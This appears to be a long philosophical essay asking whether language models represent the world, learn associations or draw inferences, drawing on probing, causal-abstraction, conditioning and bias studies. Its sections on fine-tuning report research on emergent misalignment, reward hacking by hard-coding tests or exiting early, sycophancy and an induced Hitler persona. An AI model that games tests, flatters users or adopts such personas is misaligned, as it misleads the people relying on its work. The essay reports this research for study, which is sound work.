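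Leaving everything else unchanged is also hard, because the same activations may carry information about several properties. If the model's French examples are mostly quotations, removing the information about French may also remove the information that the text is a quotation. Researchers can train a probe for quotations and check that it still works, but they cannot do this for every property. Some properties, such as "the text so far is French" and "the next word will be French", may be so closely correlated that no intervention can separate them. Harding accepts that in such cases there may be no fact about which of the two the state represents. So a causal experiment can show that the model uses something in the activations, but may not settle how to describe it.

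A state misrepresents French if it normally carries information about French but, on some occasion, the later layers treat it as indicating French when the text is in another language. A state that never carries this information doesn't represent French at all, so it can't misrepresent it. Harding tests for misrepresentation by correcting the state and checking whether the output improves. In an example Harding discusses, the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One explanation is that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activations until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, with other properties unchanged, should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

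Suppose the French unit fires on a Catalan sentence that contains "la" and whose next word is "casa" (house). The model gives "casa" a probability of 0.05 and the French word "maison" 0.3. Researchers then turn the unit down to its usual level for non-French text, and the probability of "casa" rises to 0.2. By Harding's test, the unit had misrepresented the sentence as French.

Copying an activation from another text would be a weaker test of misrepresentation. Researchers would have to assume that the state was correct in the other text, when they are trying to find out whether the model's states are correct.

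### Wrong or merely misfiring?

If a state is wrong about something, rather than merely misfiring, it should lead to behaviour that would have been right if things were as the state represents them. The "casa" case meets this condition, because "maison" would have been a sensible prediction if the text had been French. If a hardware fault sets the French unit to a huge value and the model produces gibberish, the unit has misfired, but there is little reason to say that the model took the text for French.

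The altered Othello boards meet this condition, since the predicted moves fit the boards that the researchers had written into the network. But the network's own mistakes would provide a better test, because the researchers had created these false states themselves. Li and colleagues also trained a version on championship games, and its top prediction was illegal about 5% of the time. Suppose that in one of these positions a probe reads a single disc as the wrong colour, and the network's illegal move would be legal if the disc were that colour. If correcting only that disc in the network's internal state then led it to a legal move, it would be reasonable to say that the network had been wrong about the disc.

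An experimenter can check all of this by causal means, but the experiment does not supply the standard for judging whether the output improved. In Harding's test, that standard comes from the task. The rules of Othello determine which moves are legal, and for a language model the natural standard is how well it predicts the next word. But someone could reply that the French unit means "French or Catalan" and was therefore correct about the Catalan sentence. On that view, the error lies in the later layers, which responded by favouring French words. Turning down the unit would improve the prediction whether the error lies in the unit or in the later layers, so the intervention cannot settle which view is right.

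Under Dretske's theory, the choice between them would depend on the unit's training history. That history is also causal, but intervening on the finished model cannot reveal it. Explaining misrepresentation therefore requires a fuller structured causal account than explaining use does.

Some philosophers don't use the criterion. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for its own purposes, since its test of use already checks whether behaviour gets worse as a belief becomes less accurate. Yetman objects to linking misrepresentation with failure. A driver who stays on the highways will do just as well with a map of Toronto that is accurate only about the highways, and someone who reads an accurate map upside down will keep getting lost.

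These examples show that a representation can be false without causing failure and true without bringing success. They do not show that something could be a representation without being able to be wrong. The map with the bad side streets is a counterexample to the link between falsehood and failure only because it misrepresents those streets.

### Explanations that fit too easily

Interventions are less convincing if researchers can choose freely how to match activations with what they supposedly stand for. In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm for a task and look for a map between its intermediate steps and the network's activations. They then change a step in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether both give the same answer. If the answers nearly always match, the researchers conclude that the network implements the algorithm.

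Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is empty if the map can be as complicated as anyone likes. Under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves it:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
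- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because the input can always be identified from the activations. A sufficiently complicated map can recover the input, compute what the algorithm would do, and produce activations that lead to the same answer, so the map contains the algorithm even if the network doesn't.

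Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on real language models. In one task, a text says that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and the model has to answer "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate step, which records whether the giver was the first or the second person mentioned. The models had 31 million to 410 million weights, and only the larger ones learned the task. A flexible map matched the algorithm perfectly to all of them before training, when their weights were random and they could not do the task.

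Several algorithms can also fit one network, as Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to tell whether two pairs of items were alike, meaning that the items matched in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm for this task checks each pair separately and then compares the results. Another checks only the first pair separately and does the rest in one step. With a flexible map, both algorithms fitted the network almost perfectly at every layer. Only the first algorithm has a separate state for the second pair, so the good fit doesn't show whether the network has one.

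One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the mango task, a linear map fitted the 410-million-weight model poorly at first and became a near-perfect fit only as the model learned the task, as one would expect if training had produced the relevant state. However, networks also seem to store some information non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. The worry also applies to the original Othello probes, which were non-linear. But the same kind of probe did badly on the random network, and a linear probe worked once the researchers had chosen better labels. Both results suggest that the original probes did not simply create the board information themselves.

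The other main reply is to test the map on new inputs. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that the learned map would work on other inputs. Such a test helps only if the new inputs differ enough from the training examples. Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on examples they had held back from training, and the maps still matched random networks. A harder test might use unfamiliar names and sentence patterns, as the Othello researchers used boards that could never occur in a game.

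### Similarity by chance

The evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that different models have similar inner states. Landau and Keren pointed out that such similarities can also arise partly by chance, and Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) explain how in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

Two unrelated models can appear similar by chance, especially if researchers record many activations for each input but test only a few inputs. For one widely used measure, the score expected by chance grows roughly in proportion to the number of activations divided by the number of inputs. Chance also raises the reported score more for deeper models, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons, while two 48-layer models allow 2,304.

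To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model so that they no longer correspond to those of the other, and calculate the similarity again. After many shuffles, they find the score t that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time. Where the highest possible score is 1, the corrected score is

corrected score = (observed score − t) / (1 − t)

or zero if the observed score is below t. An observed similarity of 0.30 might look respectable, but if t is 0.25, the corrected score is only about 0.07.

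They applied the correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. Before the correction, a pair's overall similarity rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. After it, the correlation was 0.45, and similarity no longer rose systematically with model size. A measure of whether two models share the same ten nearest neighbours for each input kept a correlation of about 0.85. More capable models thus seem to be increasingly alike in which inputs they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that studies reach different conclusions about convergence because they use criteria of different strength, and that sharing neighbours is among the weakest.

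Interventions also need a comparison with chance. Any large enough change to a model's activations will disturb its output, so Harding suggests comparing an intervention's effects with those of random changes of the same size. If a random change makes "est" just as unlikely as removing the information about French does, the experiment has shown nothing about French.

### Inner evidence and behaviour

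Yetman thinks the evidence is good enough to conclude that language models sometimes use representations. In his view, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. He argues that the Othello network meets all four conditions. He leaves open whether language models represent the world or only text, and whether their representations amount to beliefs.

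His main opponents think that language models work like enormous look-up tables, which pair inputs with memorised outputs. The Othello network succeeded even when its training left out a quarter of the games, which is evidence against this. A version of Patel and Pavlick's experiment that used colours instead of directions also counts against it. They gave a model 60 examples of numerical colour codes with their names, then asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. When they rotated the whole scheme, so that every code had a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same, the figure was 36%. When they paired codes and names at random, it fell to 13%.

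Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, go further and argue that such inner structures support a kind of understanding, which they divide into three levels. At the lowest level, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. At the next, it connects things with facts about them and keeps track of changes. At the highest, it replaces memorised cases with a general principle. They add that models may still rely on many mechanisms in parallel, so the models' understanding would be very unlike ours.

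Their example of the lowest level comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2024. Templeton and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates activations into many features, and found one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present. When the researchers amplified the feature, the model brought up the bridge in answer to unrelated questions. For example, it gave the bridge as its answer when asked about the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

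The model's answers when the feature is amplified are weak evidence that the feature represents the bridge. A feature that only made the words "Golden Gate Bridge" more likely would produce the same answers, just as a general tendency to answer "vermilion" makes a model call sand vermilion. The feature's response to pictures and to other languages is more informative, because a feature for one string of words would not respond to them. Beckmann and Queloz also acknowledge a debate over whether sparse autoencoders find a model's real features, since some of the features these autoencoders produce are statistical artefacts or fail on new data.

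Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that these methods are too fragile to establish that a model has beliefs, desires or intentions. The results depend heavily on the concepts researchers bring, as the change from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours" showed. A probe for truth might equally be detecting what is reasonable or what experts widely believe. Friedman and Duede grant that later studies have overcome some of the problems with negated statements, and that some of the Othello findings generalise. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tests the hypothesis on several other language models with new probing methods.

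Friedman and Duede's main objection is that a probe cannot distinguish belief from mere acceptance. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Both states can guide what the lawyer says and fit with the lawyer's other statements, so a probe might respond to both. But a belief should respond to evidence and stay much the same from one setting to another, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. They therefore want researchers to combine methods that look inside a model with demanding tests of its behaviour across many settings.

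This objection is much stronger against claims about belief than against the claim that the Othello network represents its board. Yetman also gives a reason not to rely on behaviour alone. A driver who reaches an unfamiliar school may have used a map, tried every road, or followed a habit of turning right that happened to lead there. We can't tell which from the arrival alone, so behavioural evidence has to be combined with evidence from inside the system.

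Researchers might find a state in the fine-tuned model that a probe classifies as joy, copy it into the model's processing of a prompt about calm, and see "vermilion" become more likely. If the same change had no such effect in a copy of the model trained on the two words separately, that would be good evidence that training on the pair gave the state its influence over the answer. To find out whether the state represents joy, they would also need to test whether it occurs when a text describes a joyful person without using the word "joy", and whether the model still answers "vermilion" after being told that the passage was fiction.

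## Do language models behave as if they had learned associations?

Many companies do not let outsiders inspect their models' weights or activations, so researchers often can study only the models' behaviour. They have given networks and language models versions of animal conditioning tests and borrowed tests of social bias from psychology. They have also trained models on the same bad behaviour with different prompts and compared how far the behaviour spread. In each case, the model might only have become sensitive to a cue.

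### Blocking within a prompt

Softmax attention, the standard kind, compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Linear attention is a variant that needs less computation because it keeps a running summary of the earlier tokens in a matrix. As the layer processes a token, it writes that token's key and value into the matrix, and later tokens use queries to retrieve the values. The matrix is a linear associative memory, but it starts empty with each new prompt.

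*Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) shows that several rules for writing to this matrix are identical to rules that psychologists proposed for animals. The simplest rule adds the outer product of the key and the value, regardless of what the matrix already holds. An error-correcting rule first subtracts from the value what the matrix already returns for that key. This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule again, with the key as the signal and the value as the outcome.

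Suppose a prompt pairs signal A with an outcome several times, and then pairs A and a new signal B together with the same outcome. The adding rule writes the same amount for B whatever came before, so it cannot produce blocking. Under the error-correcting rule, A already predicts most of the outcome, so B gains only a fraction of what it would have gained if A had been new. Qiao subtracts this fraction from 1 to get a blocking index:

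blocking index = 1 − (1 − rate)ⁿ

Here n is the number of trials in which A alone came before the outcome. With a rate of 0.5 and five such trials, the index is 0.97, and it stays the same no matter how many trials with both signals follow.

The behavior of the rules on their own follows from algebra, but training also shapes a network's keys and values, so a trained network might behave differently. Qiao trained small networks of one or two layers to recall pairs from a prompt, with no conditioning tasks in the training. In single-layer networks, the blocking index was 0.084 with the error-correcting rule and 0.002 with the adding rule. The first figure is far below the 0.94 that Qiao measured for the error-correcting rule by itself. The measure may partly explain the gap, because it compares only the direction of the output with the direction of the outcome, while associative strength is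 a matter of size. A second test avoided this problem by presenting B together with another signal that had its own outcome. On that test, the error-correcting networks scored 0.103 and the adding networks 0.017.

The rules also differ in extinction, which is the loss of a response when the signal keeps appearing without the outcome. Under the adding rule, a missing outcome counts as zero, so the trial adds nothing and the link stays unchanged. Under the error-correcting rule, the matrix predicts an outcome that does not occur, and correcting this error removes the link. Trained single-layer networks lost 96% of the response with the error-correcting rule and none of it with the adding rule.

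In animals, an extinguished response often returns after a delay, which suggests that extinction adds a competing memory without erasing the original. Qiao's two-layer error-correcting networks showed only 0.3% recovery once Qiao corrected for a general bias towards any outcome that had occurred in the prompt and kept the test within the prompt lengths used in training. Before these changes, about 8% of the response appeared to return. The bias affected responses even to new signals, so without the correction, a general change in responsiveness would have been mistaken for the return of an association.

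Networks with softmax attention scored only 0.014 on the second blocking test, and Qiao found no animal learning rule that matches softmax attention exactly. But blocking is a poor test of whether a network has linked two items. With eight pairs in the prompt, the adding networks recalled the right outcome 85% of the time, slightly more often than the error-correcting networks. A network that had only become more likely to produce recent outcomes could not have matched so many signals with their own outcomes. Recall is therefore better evidence of specific links than blocking, at least for links that last as long as the prompt.

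### Conditioning in conversation

*ImplicitMemBench* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests full-size language models on 100 conditioning tasks written as conversations. In four turns, a cue such as a file type or tool name comes before a bad result such as an error. Two unrelated turns follow, and then the cue returns. Another language model judges whether the first response avoids the problem, and later corrections do not count.

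Of the 17 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, DeepSeek-R1 scored highest at 69.7%. GPT-5 scored 64%, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 41.7% and the weakest model scored 35.7%. Five doctoral students got every item right. The models did much better when they had to adopt a preference (75%) than when they had to suppress a habit (17.6%). They dropped jargon for a confused user only 4% of the time.

These scores are hard to interpret because the conditioning tasks lack the controls used with animals. A model that always chose the safer directory would pass a task about directories without having learned anything from the conversation. A model that became more cautious after any error would also pass, and the mice that ran from a noise after unrelated shocks showed a similar change. To rule out both explanations, the researchers would need conversations in which the cue and the error occur just as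 often but not together. Failing a task is also hard to interpret, since a model might link jargon with confusion and still use jargon out of habit. The whole conversation is also still in the prompt when the cue returns, so a model might simply refer back to it.

Qin and colleagues included a control in their tests of priming, where earlier material influences a later response. The model reads either an evocative paragraph, for example about an Arctic expedition, or a dry technical text. After two neutral turns, it invents something such as a name or a slogan, and a judge scores how much of the theme appears only after the evocative text. The models scored between 42 and 52, on a scale where a score above 80 means the theme transformed the whole answer. The comparison shows that the theme made a difference, but priming does not require a link between two items, since a general readiness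 to write about ice would be enough to produce it.

*Context Engineering for Trustworthiness* applies the Rescorla–Wagner rule to how a model weighs conflicting passages in its prompt. V no longer measures a link between a signal and an outcome. It is the probability that the model bases its answer on one type of passage, such as fake news, so the values for all the types add up to 1. The number g determines how much the competing types count:

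change in V = ab(1 − V − g × sum of the other Vs) = ab(1 − g)(1 − V)

An extra passage of a given type adds more influence when passages of that type have little influence on the answer so far. The first bad passage should therefore do the most harm, and several models' responses fitted this prediction well. One piece of fake news among twenty accurate passages lowered the quality of GPT-4o's answers by 23%.

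The good fit is weak evidence of association. The original rule counts competing signals in full, so g is 1 and the formula predicts no change. The adapted rule works only because it weakens the competition that explains blocking. This leaves a curve of diminishing returns, which many other processes would also produce. The experiment measured how far a passage swayed the answer, which is causal sensitivity, and didn't pair anything with an outcome.

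### Stereotypes in word pairs

Tests of social bias look for associations that a model already has. An early one, the Word Embedding Association Test from 2017, uses the vectors that represent words. *Bias in AI systems* explains that the test measures the cosine similarity between two sets of words, such as names and words about careers or family. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1. If female names are closer to "family" and male names are closer to "career", the vectors contain a gender stereotype.

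The stereotypes probably come from ordinary text. *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* reports that words for women occur more often near words about nursing, and words for men more often near words about doctors. Many of these patterns also appear in children's books and in speech to children. But the embedding test only measures how close the vectors are, and a model may not use that closeness when it answers a question.

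Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, tested behaviour instead, and published the work in a journal in 2025. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words as fast as they can and usually do so faster when the pairings fit a stereotype. A language model has no comparable reaction time, so the researchers gave it a shuffled list of words and asked it to write one of two names or labels after each. For names such as Julia and Ben, and words about weddings and offices, the score is

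bias = (share of Julia's words that are about weddings) + (share of Ben's words that are about offices) − 1

A score of 1 means the model followed the stereotype every time, and 0 means no bias. In one test, GPT-4 assigned each of fourteen school subjects to "girl" or "boy". Five of the seven subjects it assigned to "girl" were humanities and five of the seven it assigned to "boy" were sciences, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. In another test, it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black", for a score of 1.

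GPT-4 had shown almost no bias on direct tests. When a question did not give enough information to choose between two people, 98% of its answers stated this. But across eight models, Bai and colleagues found biased pairings for 19 of 21 stereotypes. They also asked the models to make small decisions, such as which of two invented candidates should apply for which job. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend the Black candidate for a secretarial job and the white candidate for an executive one. The pairing scores predicted such decisions better than measures based on embeddings. Somewhat newer models behave similarly. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports an average score of 0.38 over 12,000 trials on medical topics, with 0.45 for GPT-4o and 0.22 for a very small model.

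The pairing score rules out one kind of general tendency, which is favoring one name whatever the word. Suppose a model gives Julia six of the seven wedding words and six of the seven office words. Half of Julia's words are about weddings and half of Ben's are about offices, so the score is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1, which is zero. A high score requires the choice of name to depend on the kind of word, so it is evidence of a specific connection.

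A high score does not show how strong the connection is. If a model always chose the more probable name, it would get the same perfect score whether the stereotyped answer had a probability of 51% or 99%. The choices are also not independent, since a model that has put two wedding words with Julia may put the rest there for consistency. It may have treated the task as sorting the list into two groups, and used the stereotype as the most obvious way to do so.

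Someone can also know a stereotype without accepting it. People who reject the idea that science is for boys could still guess which answers a stereotyped quiz expects. According to *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT pointed out the bias in its own pairings as soon as it was questioned. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that some of these biases shrink when a model reasons before answering. It also notes that psychologists still disagree about what the original test measures in people, and that people's scores correlate only weakly with the attitudes they report.

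The score also does not show how the model acquired the connection. The match with ordinary text makes it very plausible that the model learned it from pairings, but this evidence is correlational. A proper control would be to train a second model on text in which the same names and words occur just as often, but no longer together. Bai and colleagues say that they do not mean to speculate about the mechanisms behind the biases.

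### The same behaviour, requested or not

In training experiments, researchers can control what a model learns from. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with hidden security flaws, and found that the models also began to lie and give dangerous advice on other subjects. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. The effect was much weaker when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class about security.

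Two groups then turned this observation into a method called inoculation prompting. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned copies of a model on the same bad responses, with or without an added instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without the instruction, both sets of models still wrote insecure code, but those trained with it misbehaved much less on other subjects. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that three models with 6.9 billion weights gave misaligned answers 6.6% to 7.3% of the time after training on the bad responses alone, and 0.2% to 0.3% of the time after training with a strong instruction added.

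A causal account that describes only the trained response leaves out this difference. Requests for code now cause insecure code in both groups, but only one group also gives dangerous advice. The account has to include how the training examples related the behaviour to the prompt.

In a simpler experiment, Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers to maths problems, with every answer written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model picked up both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it later answered in Spanish without capitals. The training answers were the same each time, so the instruction determined which habit carried over after training.

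*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) found similar effects in four other settings. In one, every training example was a program that passed the visible test by hard-coding the expected answer, so it failed on other inputs. Models cheated less after training if the training prompts had asked for exactly this kind of program. With two of the four instructions tried, the model solved more problems correctly than before training, presumably because it had still learned to write valid code. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to use a particular programming language, worked much worse.

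Tan and colleagues suggest that an instruction works by making the bad responses less surprising. If the instruction already leads the model to predict Spanish, the prediction error is small and training does little to make it speak Spanish in general. This closely resembles blocking, with the instruction as the established signal. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that brought out the behaviour more strongly before training usually suppressed its spread better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. The explanation is incomplete, however, because the instructions in the cheating experiment worked even though none of them made the untrained model cheat.

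Inoculation also fails sometimes. Wichers and colleagues reported that it made models less likely to agree with a user's wrong answer to a maths problem. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* repeated the experiment with a test designed to prevent shortcuts, and found that the models rarely corrected the user.

### Is the prompt just another stimulus?

A sceptic could reply that the instruction is just another stimulus. A model that has always misbehaved when given the instruction has learned to misbehave when it is present, and so misbehaves less without it.

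There is good evidence that language models behave in many ways as if they had learned associations. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retested models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the question came with remarks about a class like those in the training data. Another experiment used training data that led a model to take on the identity of Adolf Hitler. When trained without an inoculation instruction, the model gave his name as its own 31% of the time. Models trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never did so without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time when the instruction was present.

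Prompts with quite different meanings could also trigger the behaviour. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought out the Hitler persona, despite meaning the opposite. The trigger therefore seems to depend at least partly on the instruction's wording, not only on its meaning.

The sceptic can also point to *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026), which repeated inoculation experiments in seven settings and added fixed prompts unrelated to the behaviour, such as a fact about Venus. In some settings these irrelevant prompts also stopped habits from spreading, though not in the experiment with Spanish and capitals. When the researchers reworded the inoculating instruction thousands of ways, so that no fixed phrase marked the training examples, it often lost much of its effect. Part of the effect of inoculation is therefore ordinary dependence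 on context, but the researchers could not say how much because they did only one training run for each condition.

Ordinary dependence on a fixed prompt cannot explain everything, because a prompt's effect can depend on what it was paired with earlier. Tan and colleagues first trained a model to answer in capitals after "You are Alice" and in Spanish after "You are Bob". They then trained it on answers in capitalized Spanish, with one of the two names as the instruction. After training with Bob's name, the model answered in Spanish less often in general. Training with Alice's name reduced the use of capitals instead, though less strongly. Both names were fixed phrases and the answers were the same, so dependence on a fixed prompt should have affected both habits alike. The names also had no such effect without the first stage of training.

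The sceptic can correctly call "You are Bob" a stimulus, but to predict its effect, the sceptic has to say that training connected it with Spanish and not with capitals. That is a structured causal account of a specific link that the model acquired from a pairing, and it does not require the model to represent Bob as a person.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, show that contingency matters as well. In their training data, 5% of the material contained a desired habit without the undesired one. They repeated these clean examples until the clean examples made up a quarter of the training. In one version, every example carried an instruction asking for the undesired habit. In the other, the clean examples instead carried various prompts that did not ask for it. The responses and the number of repetitions were identical, but the undesired habit appeared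 less often unprompted in the second version. That model had been trained on clean answers without the instruction, so the instruction better predicted which answers would contain the undesired habit.

They also replaced up to half of the bad responses that came after the instruction with clean ones. The bad habit then weakened even when the instruction was present, and its strength was roughly proportional to the share of bad responses that remained. Rescorla's rats likewise feared a tone less when it predicted shocks less reliably.

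### Linking two traits before training one

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to supply the changed frame before training instead of in the prompt. They fine-tuned a model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before the tests can run. After fine-tuning, the model spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged in a debate. The researchers then trained it by trial and error on coding problems where such tricks earned a reward.

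The documents did not stop misbehaviour from spreading. On an overall measure of misalignment, models that had trained on them scored between 0.37 and 0.55 after learning to hack, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not. Models trained with an inoculating instruction scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack. What a model says about a behaviour is therefore a poor guide to what else it will do after learning that behaviour. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents could not override a connection between hacking and misbehaviour that the model had acquired from far more text.

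They had more success with a new connection. Another set of about 19,000 documents described reward hackers as consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. Training on these documents and training in reward hacking together made the model much more likely to give consequentialist reasons for its moral judgements, but neither did so alone. This resembles Frolov's experiment with the black square and the metronome, and it is hard to explain as two separate changes in responsiveness that happened to add up. The experiment lacked a control set of documents that mentioned reward hackers and consequentialists just as often without connecting them.

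## Are a language model's transitions associations or inferences?

Jose and Stastny apparently connected reward hacking with consequentialism inside a model, but their experiment leaves open how the connection works. The idea of a reward hacker might simply bring up consequentialist ideas, as "salt" brings up "pepper", which would be an association. Or the model might reason that reward hackers are consequentialists and that it hacks rewards, so it is a consequentialist. That would be an inference, because the first two thoughts would be its reasons for the third.

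### Why "green" and "toucan" do not make a thought

The standard analysis defines an association as a direct causal link between mental states, so it assumes that the system has representations to link.

Thinking that a toucan is green attributes a colour to a bird, and the thought is false if the bird is black. Merely linking "green" with "toucan" attributes nothing, so the link can be strong or weak but not true or false. Suppose one person thinks that birds fly, while another thinks of birds and then of flying. "Birds" reliably leads to "fly" in both people, so a theory that mentions only associations cannot explain how they differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of predication. Such a theory also has trouble with word order. "Audrey wronged Max" and "Max wronged Audrey" contain the same three ideas, but they imply different things about who should apologise.

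Language models usually give different answers about who should apologise in these two cases. A defender of association could reply that the model links whole sentences with their consequences, since a complete thought can be one end of an association. But a model can answer correctly about two people whose names never appeared together in its training data, so it cannot store a separate link for every sentence. The encyclopedia reports that Lake and Baroni trained networks on many related tasks in 2023, and that these networks could then interpret new combinations of familiar elements. Philosophers still disagree about whether such networks combine ideas as people do.

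Other transitions in language models look more like bare links, as when an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters leads to the Hitler persona. So the same model may make some transitions that depend on a sentence's meaning and others that depend only on which words it contains.

### The test by reasons

The philosophers Eric Mandelbaum and Jake Quilty-Dunn propose telling associations from inferences by how each can be changed. Suppose someone eats lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and then vomits. The smell will make them feel sick from then on, even if they learn that somebody had poisoned the fish and that lutefisk itself is harmless. Offering someone $50,000 to stop associating salt with pepper would not work either. John Locke had already written, in his chapter on the association of ideas, that "it is not in the power of reason to help us".

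Extinction and counterconditioning can change an association. In extinction, the signal keeps appearing without the outcome. Counterconditioning attaches the opposite value to something, as when a person who likes ducks repeatedly meets them together with something unpleasant. An inference, by contrast, responds to reasons. If I infer from a wet street that it has rained, and then learn that a cleaning lorry has just gone by, I will give up the conclusion at once.

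The result of the test is not always obvious in advance. Social psychologists have usually treated people's implicit attitudes as associations. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research in which people read about a man who broke into a building and seemed to ransack it. When they learned that he was saving people from a fire, their implicit attitude to him changed immediately, without repeated pairing of the man with good things.

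### Stoljar and Zhang's argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue that ChatGPT does not think. They claim that thinkers are by nature rational, and that ChatGPT, if it thinks, is not rational because it does not respond correctly to its evidence.

They call a system rational if most of its inferences are correct, meaning that the premises support the conclusions. As Gottlieb and colleagues explain the argument, a language model would fail this standard because its premises could only be about patterns in words. It might draw a conclusion about Paris from beliefs about which words tend to follow "Paris", but those beliefs would not support the conclusion. If its conclusions were about words too, some of its inferences might be correct, but they would give it no information about the world.

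Gottlieb and colleagues reject the premise that thinkers must be rational. To be irrational in this sense is to make incorrect inferences, which are still inferences. A mathematics teacher who finds a bad step in a student's proof still thinks the student made an inference. Since inferring is a kind of thinking, an irrational language model would be a thinker.

This reply is right about the student, but it may not answer Stoljar and Zhang's main point. The teacher has plenty of evidence that the student can reason, because most of the student's other steps are correct. Stoljar and Zhang have in mind a system whose supposed premises never support its conclusions. They think it would be better to say that such a system makes no inferences than to say that it makes only bad ones. The weaker part of their argument seems to be the claim that a model's premises could only be about words. Whether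 that is true depends on what the model's inner states represent.

### Four ways to change a model

Gottlieb and colleagues think that language models are neither rational nor irrational. Their case that the models think only by association, if at all, applies the test by reasons:

- If extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a transition between two mental states, and reasons cannot, then the transition is probably an association.
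- Extinction and counterconditioning can directly change a language model's mental transitions, and reasons cannot.
- A language model's mental transitions are therefore probably associations.

To defend the second premise, they consider four ways of changing a model's behavior. The first is to continue its initial training on more text. They imagine a model trained only on Noam Chomsky's sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", so it always continues "sleep" with "furiously". If its developers then train it on all of Wikipedia, where "sleep" often appears without "furiously", it will eventually be more likely to produce a word such as "peacefully". They regard this as a clear case of extinction.

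Developers can also fine-tune a model on people's ratings of its answers. A model trained on internet forums might tell a user that a question is stupid. If raters give such answers low scores, the training program changes the weights to make those answers less likely. Gottlieb and colleagues call this counterconditioning because the low score works like a negative value attached to the answer, though they do not mean that the model feels anything.

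A third option is to adjust the temperature, which controls how randomly the program picks the next token. At zero, it always picks the most probable token, while higher settings give less probable ones a better chance. Gottlieb and colleagues consider this too indirect to count, and compare it to electrodes that make someone think of food whenever they try to solve an equation. The electrodes would disrupt inferences and associations alike, so we couldn't tell from their effect which kind of transition the person had been making. The comparison is fair, since temperature only affects how the program picks a token after the network has scored the candidates.

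Conversation looks like the best remaining candidate for changing a model by reasons. If a user points out that Baltimore is not in Texas, a model may stop calling it the capital of Texas. Models can also pick up rules from a prompt. Given the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 5, and 3 and 7, a model can pair 4 with 9, as if it had found the rule y = 2x + 1. Gottlieb and colleagues accept that this looks like learning, but not much like associative learning.

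They still deny that the model responds to a reason. Someone can have a reason without acting on it, and acting on a reason requires believing it. They hold that a model's lasting beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights, which conversation doesn't change. The model therefore cannot come to believe what the user says, and so cannot act on it as a reason.

They also consider a less demanding view, on which a conversation changes a model rationally if it directs the model's attention to what matters. But people's attention is open to rational criticism only when an inference guides it, as when a prejudiced employer concludes that part of a CV is not worth reading. So we would have to know whether a model makes inferences before we could know whether its attention is open to such criticism. That is a good reason to suspend judgement about conversation, but the second premise is the stronger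 claim that reasons do not change the model.

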